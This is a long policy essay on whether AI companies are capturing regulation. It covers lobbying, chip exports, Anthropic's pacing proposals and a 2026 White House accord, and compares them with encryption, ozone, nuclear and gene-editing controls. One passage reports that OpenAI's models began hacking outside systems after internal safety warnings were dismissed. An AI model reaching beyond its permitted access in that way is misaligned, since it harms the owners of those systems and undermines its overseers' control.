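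Officials who move into industry take their influence with them. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an EU AI Act exemption that would have covered the company. Companies also pay for some technical staff in Congress. A former staffer thought such expertise made the most extreme regulation less likely, which could make laws better or weaker.

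Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One reason they gave was that AI companies had not yet succeeded commercially, which is no longer true. The other was that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about frontier models, since a company that can pay for the chips can pay for an audit, but it doesn't apply to smaller companies that hope to grow.

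The study provides better evidence of the channels of industry influence than of their effects. A channel that 15 experts named may have changed fewer laws than one that four named. The sample was also small and not random. Most of the experts thought industry had not captured American AI policy at that time.

### Removing or weakening limits

Companies and interest groups of all kinds reported spending $5.3 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, according to *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. That is one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main federal market regulators. The newspaper argues that nobody would spend so much simply to have fewer rules, so companies must want rules that suit them. This conclusion does not follow from the total, which also includes spending on lobbying for weaker rules,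 tax breaks and government contracts.

Only part of this spending concerns AI, but industry dominates that part too. According to a count that Wei and his co-authors cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels that year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

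AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One expert said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Such funds can influence even legislators they never oppose, who may drop a bill to avoid becoming a target.

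#### The campaign against state laws

Much of the industry wants a single national standard to replace state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Opponents of state laws then turned to the December 2025 presidential order and a new federal law.

OpenAI published a plan for such a law in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology explains that the plan includes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. At the time, policymakers in Washington were looking for a federal approach, and two members of Congress, one from each party, had just drafted their own bill. A company with a full proposal ready at such a moment can do a lot to set the agenda.

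Such a law would extend the states' basic safeguards to the whole country if it let states set stricter rules. Otherwise, today's modest requirements would become the strictest in the country, and only Congress could tighten them.

#### China as an argument against regulation

In 2023, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, described how the industry and parts of the national security establishment had used competition with China as an argument against regulation. Many of the rules they opposed had little to do with the dangers of AI. For example, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a news photographer captured, included the reply that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".

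Three years later, a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials made a similar argument in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. The US Chamber of Commerce then cited the race with China as an argument against a federal privacy bill.

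The argument often relied on the false assumption that American companies' Chinese competitors had no rules to follow. AI Now points out that the Chinese government was tightening antitrust and data protection rules at the time, and had taken action against Alibaba and Tencent.

According to one of Wei's experts, by early 2024 companies were regularly telling policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China. This argument could be true even though it serves the companies' interests, and a rule that halved the speed of research would affect competition far more than a privacy law would. But officials have good reason to ask how many months of delay a particular rule would cause, because companies have made the same argument about rules that would cause almost none.

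#### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia wants the limits on selling its chips to China removed. It earns money from every chip it sells there, and each sale reduces the American advantage in compute that would give the United States room to slow AI development.

In April 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the restriction in public and in a meeting with Trump, and the government reversed it that July. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The same month, Congress left a proposal that Nvidia had opposed out of its annual defence bill. The proposal would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

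Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that if Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will build on Huawei's, and the United States will lose its influence over the technology. Facebook used the fear of China to argue for leaving American companies alone, while Nvidia uses it to argue for supplying their Chinese competitors. Because the same fear can be used to support such different policies, officials cannot judge a policy merely by whether someone says it will help to beat China.

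Nvidia's success does not prove capture, because the government received part of the revenue and had its own reasons to want China to depend on American chips. The company also has less control than its 2025 victories suggest, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 and Washington restricted rented compute in November 2026.

### Limits that burden rivals

A leading company can also gain from stricter rules if they cost its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Critics accuse Anthropic of this, most often citing licences, compute thresholds, outside evaluators and exemptions from antitrust law.

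#### Licences and thresholds

A licensing system would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. In June 2026, Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal modeled on aircraft regulation. It would require outside testing of frontier models above a compute threshold and let the government block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

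That August, David Sacks attacked a related idea for a body modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China won. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports this attack and his October 2025 accusation that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

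Licences can favour large companies in two ways. First, the required tests may cost about the same whatever a company's size. At $25 million, Scott Alexander's estimate for the testing in recent state bills, they would add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 10% to the cost of a $250 million run. Second, waiting for a licence is harder for a company with one product and little cash than for a company that already sells several models.

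A compute threshold reduces this problem by exempting smaller models. Townhall objects that Anthropic would pass an approval process based on model size and startups would not, but a startup below the threshold would not need approval. The burden would fall on a company that had grown just large enough to cross the threshold. A fixed threshold would also cover more companies each year as compute became cheaper, and companies already licensed would have little reason to ask the government to raise it.

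A compute threshold can also weaken a law. According to one of Wei's experts, companies tried to raise the threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. The number chosen determines whether a threshold protects small companies, burdens them or exempts the dangerous models, and officials need technical advice on details like this.

A rule requiring every company to be able to withdraw an unsafe model would effectively ban publishing model weights, because published copies can't be recalled. That would help Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed, against companies that give theirs away. The rule might still be sensible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would benefit closed companies just as much if that danger weren't real.

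In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies to settle a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and kept the resulting framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies objected. A month later Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that some security details might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture.

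#### Evaluators

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without that power, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Part of Karpf's objection is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who has the same skills and works in the same office for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators instead earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in the company.

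The existing evaluators have ties to the AI industry. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, the sister of CEO Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

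These ties are a reason to want other evaluators as well, but they do not show that METR's findings are wrong. The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration did not test METR's independence, because it supported Amodei's case for pacing. A finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be better evidence of independence.

#### Antitrust exemptions

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such agreements raise antitrust concerns because competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more. A joint slowdown has some of the same effects, since customers wait longer for better models and no company has to spend as much to keep up with the others.

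Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Gan thinks the law could treat agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. In his model, the common rule that sharply cuts the risk is the one that maximises the companies' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out what customers would gain from better models and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. Companies setting the pace among themselves would have no reason to consider either, so the public would need representation even if the agreement made AI much safer.

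### The charge against pacing and Amodei's reply

Sacks replied to the September essay the next day, saying "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like. He added that they already have a commercial reason to be careful, because they could owe enormous damages if their models enabled a serious cyberattack. If they insisted on their preferred regulation first, he would see it as another attempt at regulatory capture.

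Sacks has a good point about measures that burden companies little, such as admitting evaluators, which Anthropic did without waiting for a law. His argument is weaker on speed, because in Gan's model a company that slows down alone hurts its own chances and achieves much less than a common rule would. He also wrote that the easiest solution was for the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but in the same post he rejected any suspension of the law that might forbid such an agreement.

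Critics with very different politics make a similar charge. Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) says he thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against new rules that would create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

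China's *Global Times* accuses Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to a quotation in Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. The accusation has some force against Amodei's support for chip controls, which would restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors at no direct cost to Anthropic. It is a weaker objection to limits on research, which would slow American companies first.

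Amodei anticipated the accusation in September, when he wrote that Anthropic had always argued for well-considered regulation, even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture for doing so. His November essay answers more specifically. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he proposes would apply only to frontier companies and would let states impose stricter rules. It would not protect companies from lawsuits, which answers Townhall's complaint that the first essay said nothing about liability. He wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

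Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

Exempting smaller companies removes most of the danger to startups, but it does not address the complaint that pacing protects the leader. Gan notes that when every company obeys the same limit, their order stays the same. A second-tier frontier company that had hoped to overtake Anthropic through faster self-improvement would lose that chance. The more a law slows development, the more it helps whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, so this benefit alone does not show that capture was the purpose.

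Several critics would rather rely on existing law. Townhall favours liability because its cost grows with the harm a product does, whereas an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Karpf cites the former FTC chair Lina Khan, who says the commission could use its existing powers more aggressively. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Such measures are harder for incumbents to turn against newcomers, but they mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Although a court can make a company pay for a hacked server, no company could pay for a catastrophe of the kind Amodei fears. Liability would slow research only if companies expected to be sued over what they were about to build.

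### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, Trump and six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, under which each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

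1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
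4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the text, in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump's AI accord has no legal force, though he called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge of supervision and names no auditors. The companies do not have to publish their audit results, and the accord does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

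The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the problem as largely solved. The same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee might have forced the executives to heed the warnings, but only if the team could reach the board and the board was willing to overrule the executives.

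Gan applied his racing model to the accord and found that the accord would not slow the companies down. Each company can still choose how much compute to put into research, and finishing early improves its chance of winning the prize as much as before. The three companies in the model therefore still put 50% of their compute into research.

The audits could still make development safer by leading companies to do more safety research. Gan estimates the effect of every company raising the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by putting all their remaining compute into capabilities research, leaving none for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Combining the same safety share with a common limit on research would lower the probability to 4%.

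Making safety research more productive has a similar drawback. If companies learned 50% more from each month of it, the risk would fall from 75% to 51% at an unchanged pace. But safer development would also make companies less afraid of speed, so they would raise their research share from 50% to 78%. The faster pace would cancel about a third of the improvement, leaving the risk at 59%.

The model cannot show how well a particular auditor would do the job, but Gan's conclusion about speed depends less on the exact figures. If the four layers became law, companies could comply fully and still race as fast as they do now.

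### Telling capture from sincere agreement

A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described laws that have two kinds of supporters as the work of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. Il Foglio remarks that with AI the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. If so, asking whether Amodei is sincere will not settle much. Four other questions give better evidence:

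- Who bears the cost of the rule?
- Who supplies the expertise that regulators rely on?
- Does the company accept rules that bind itself?
- Does its position change when its interest does?

The last question is harder to answer when evidence of danger also changes a company's interests. OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. If it did so because of the Hugging Face incident, it may have learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation. A change in position is easier to interpret when only the evidence or only the company's interests have changed.

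#### Amodei's proposed law

Most of the burden would fall on frontier companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic could afford the evaluators, since the Accenture contract is $200 million a year, roughly 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next would be a heavier burden. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The law therefore does much more than make rivals copy what Anthropic already does, although frontier companies that are behind would bear the same burden without having a lead to protect.

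Expertise is the weakest part of the proposal. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and a qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without better safety. An agency with its own well-paid specialists could do this independently. If the agency borrowed its staff from METR and Accenture, Anthropic would have close ties to the people judging Anthropic and its competitors. Wei and his co-authors recommend building expertise inside government and finding independent funding for outside groups, which would help.

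Anthropic has accepted some limits before any law required them. It delayed its next model and waits 14 days before using a new one for research, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone. The company also treats these measures as experiments that it can end. This behavior is consistent with either a fear of losing ground or a desire mainly to restrain rivals. Anthropic would give much stronger evidence of sincerity if it kept to a long wait while a competitor was ahead.

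Anthropic's history counts in Amodei's favour. He asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and Google and had no lead to protect. Alberto similarly argues that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. But Anthropic later dropped its commitment to define the next level of safeguards in advance, which suggests that it may abandon its own promises under pressure.

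On balance, the evidence fits the view that Anthropic wants real limits but prefers ones it can accept. That preference can still distort policy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's plan is more explicit than those of other large AI companies, but that critics think it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. If Congress starts from Amodei's text, it may treat a ban as extreme without weighing it, and this agenda-setting could happen even if everyone involved were sincere.

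#### The accord

The White House Accord does worse on the same questions. It requires little new of its signatories, because frontier companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, as AI Central points out. The companies choose their own auditors and will develop the standards together. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for stronger measures only weeks earlier.

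That doesn't prove the companies captured the White House. Trump had refused a slowdown before they arrived, and Amodei signed something weaker than he had asked for. Wei and his co-authors define capture as a result caused by industry influence, and the government's own unwillingness to regulate may have caused most of this one. Huang, who had opposed a slowdown all along, got a text that does not limit Nvidia's sales or how fast its customers develop AI.

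A law based on the accord would be easier to judge. AI Central argues that under such a law, the signatories would have written the rules themselves and complied before anyone else had to, while smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build the same safety organisation from scratch. Exempting smaller companies would remove much of that burden. But if the law also stopped states from going further, the leading companies would have avoided the risk of stricter rules by accepting duties they already perform, and they could continue developing AI as fast as they liked.

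## What earlier attempts to restrain technologies show

Governments have tried before to hold back technologies that companies wanted to sell and other countries wanted to have. When such an attempt fails, two questions help to separate industry influence from cross-border spread:

1. Would the rule have held if no foreign rival had existed?
2. Would the rule have slowed the technology worldwide if no company had lobbied?

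The table gives the four possible pairs of answers for a rule that failed.

| Would have held without foreign rivals | Would have slowed the technology worldwide without lobbying | What defeated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Cross-border spread |
| No | Yes | Industry influence |
| Yes | Yes | Both together, since neither was enough alone |
| No | No | Either one alone, or something else entirely |

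If a rule succeeded, both answers are yes, and what needs explaining is why neither force broke it.

The answers are judgements, because both questions ask about things that never happened. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that history offers no direct counterfactuals. The answers also depend on which cases are considered. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. Such cases are easy to forget, so restraint may look rarer than it was.

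### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s almost all users were military. Then IBM and several academics developed methods that businesses could use, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. An NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers gave the talk anyway after Stanford consulted its lawyers, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

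The government had more success with products than with research. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence that named each foreign customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that this also weakened security inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and separate versions for home and export were expensive, so strong encryption became hard to find anywhere. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

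In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with a software company, RSA Data Security, to speed up approval for products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key, the length used in the American government's own standard.

The programmer Philip Zimmermann had meanwhile written Pretty Good Privacy, an email program with far longer keys than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

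Foreign companies were also selling encryption that American export controls kept US companies from selling abroad. By May 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering banks better encryption than they could get in American browsers, and won half of the European market. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American companies sales of other software too.

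An industry coalition that wanted looser rules paid for part of this survey, and the number of products is a poor guide to their sales. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels indicated.

In November 1996 President Clinton declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that courts could not review the facts about those products without exposing secrets. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes the order. In 1998 the United States persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits, which members had previously been free to export. But each country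 could decide how to apply the agreement. Soon afterwards, reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, convinced many Europeans that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from American surveillance.

American companies had lobbied against the controls on encryption exports throughout. In 1999 a bill to loosen them passed all five House committees that considered it. That September Vice President Al Gore, who needed Silicon Valley's support in his campaign for president, announced that the government would loosen the controls itself. From 14 January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products after a single review. The European Union removed controls on encryption trade with its members and close partners that June, and the United States matched it within weeks.

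Without foreign rivals, the companies would have lost their best argument, and the rule might have lasted some years longer. It would still have faced trouble at home, because internet commerce needed encryption, the armed forces wanted cheap commercial products with good security, and a graduate student named Daniel Bernstein had won in two federal courts by arguing that publishing code was free speech. Even without lobbying, the rule would have slowed the technology less each year, because programmers abroad could add encryption to open-source software. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users could still get it, including those who probably worried the NSA most.

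Encryption therefore comes closest to the first row of the table, and industry used foreign competition to win votes in Congress. The case is a poor example of regulatory capture, because the outcome the companies won matched an independent view of the public interest. The National Academies panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even though the panel included many former officials and 13 of its 16 members had received security clearances.

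Once researchers had published the methods, encryption required few scarce resources besides skilled programmers, and anyone could copy the code. The export controls benefited intelligence agencies and, unintentionally, companies like Brokat. Violations were hard to detect because, as the Commerce Department admitted, encryption is often built into other products and people can send it over the internet, although valuable sales tend to leave a commercial trail.

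### Gases that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but producers resisted wider limits.

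In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced its support for international limits. The evidence had grown stronger, but DuPont also had commercial reasons. If the United States acted alone, only American producers would suffer, whereas a treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont was also developing substitutes, which cost more and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs.

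Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them stop using CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

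Article 4 of the protocol addressed the risk that companies would move production to countries outside the treaty. It banned members from importing CFCs from those countries, and later from exporting CFCs to them or buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. It also asked members to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs to those countries. A company that moved its factory outside the treaty would have lost its largest markets.

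The method for making CFCs was decades old and easy to copy, but the Montreal Protocol made producers' access to rich customers depend on membership. The ban benefited companies that sold substitutes, and it benefited the public by reducing exposure to ultraviolet radiation. The rule was strong even though DuPont was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, meaning that it profited from a rule others supported for moral reasons.

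Atmospheric measurements can reveal breaches of a ban on gases. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The cheating had gone on for years, but researchers discovered it without needing access to factories.

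Restrictions on CFCs overcame both industry opposition and the risk that production would expand abroad, though they might not have in 1980. Industry opposition alone was then enough to prevent strong limits in the United States, and a national ban would have left foreign producers free to expand. Substitutes later weakened the opposition, and the Montreal Protocol's trade measures removed most of the advantage of staying outside the treaty.

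### Nuclear weapons

The United States' Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, was founded in 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty let five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to build any and got access to civilian nuclear technology.

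President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six but later dismantled them.

The treaty only partly explains why countries stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of a September 2026 essay from the American journal of that name, describes the reasons in particular countries. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade if they complied. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil turned to regional cooperation after they became democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to resist outside pressure and built weapons.

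A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make but can be counted. The knowledge of how to build one was much harder to contain. Ord found that Soviet spies had defeated the security of the wartime Manhattan Project. Vermeer adds that a nuclear secret could not be recovered once lost, and that dedicated research could produce the same knowledge independently. Governments therefore concentrated on controlling materials, tests and missiles. The five recognised nuclear powers gained most from restraint because they kept their weapons, but other countries also benefited from having fewer nuclear neighbours.

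IAEA inspectors compare the material a country declares with its records and with their own measurements. In 1992 they used this method to discover that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. The method works less well for sites that a country hides. Inspectors learned the size of Iraq's secret programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

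The Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Private companies had little say in this, so lobbying explains very little of the outcome. The failures came from foreign governments, and some of the regime's own supporters helped the weapons spread. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from 1953, probably accelerated proliferation, although it also produced many of the institutions that now limit it.

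### Heritable genome editing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes could cause cancer in people. A committee of scientists asked for a voluntary worldwide halt to certain experiments. Paul Berg, who led the effort, later wrote that academic and industrial laboratories all observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under specific restrictions.

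By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a far more precise way to edit genes. Scientists could now alter a human embryo so that the person's descendants would inherit the change. Many called for a halt to such uses until people agreed on how to proceed safely and ethically. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from embryos edited to make them resistant to HIV. His work broke Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

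This remains the one well-known breach. Vermeer considers it a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. He also finds that agreement has since weakened. Some leading scientists opposed a new call for a moratorium in 2019, and later reports from the National Academies and the World Health Organization set out conditions for going ahead instead of recommending a ban.

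The tools for making heritable edits to human embryos are cheap, and researchers have published the methods. Embryos, fertility clinics and doctors willing to risk their licences are scarce, and medical regulators already supervise all three. Scientists have given up little so far by holding back, since they can still use CRISPR to treat patients without altering their descendants. Their restraint also protects the field from a public reaction against the whole technology.

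He Jiankui's work became public because a journalist found documents about the trial online, just before the scientist was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong. He Jiankui wanted recognition, but a clinic that wanted only to please paying parents would have kept quiet, so there could be other breaches that never became public.

The limits on editing human embryos have not faced the strong pressure from foreign rivals and lobbyists that broke the encryption controls. No government has feared that another would gain power by editing a few embryos, and no large company has depended on selling the procedure.

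### Frontier AI on the same four points

#### What is scarce

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models compute controls on nuclear governance, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out commitments and the IAEA checks them. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue that the comparison is misleading because AI has no input that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Smugglers move chips, better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs, and China may eventually learn to make its own. They also point out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

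Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strong against the hope of permanently keeping advanced AI from spreading, but weaker against the case for pacing. They accept that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and say that the policy question is what to do with that time. Pacing is one answer. They also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case AI would resemble the bomb more closely when control mattered most.

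#### What others can copy

A published model resembles Pretty Good Privacy, because nobody can recall the copies and an American government that tried to forbid publication might lose in court. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any rule that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The resemblance is weaker when it comes to building frontier models. Pretty Good Privacy ran on an ordinary computer and worked as well abroad as in the United States, but a model like Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips just to run, and training its successor takes far more.

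#### Who gains from restraint

AI companies have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, but a company that has slowed down can't offer an equivalent to a customer who needs a stronger model. The leading company might gain from a limit that preserves its position, but it would not earn new revenue from selling a substitute, as DuPont could.

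The ozone treaty's trade measures would also work less well for AI. Companies made CFCs to sell, so closing markets removed the reason to produce them. A frontier company can use a model for its own research without selling it, and a government may want one for its armed forces.

Vermeer draws a warning from encryption, where the government set national security against the success of its own industry and eventually lost. Pacing AI development creates the same conflict. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes of Asilomar that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Vermeer notes that even many signatories of the 2023 open letter ignored it.

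States built the first nuclear weapons in laboratories they could give orders to, while private companies build frontier AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of these companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The harm from a released model would come later and through its users, but one person can still decide to release it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework.

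China could see a pacing agreement that preserved the American lead the way Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't always favour restraint. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China cited the Manhattan Project as a model for racing to acquire advanced AI.

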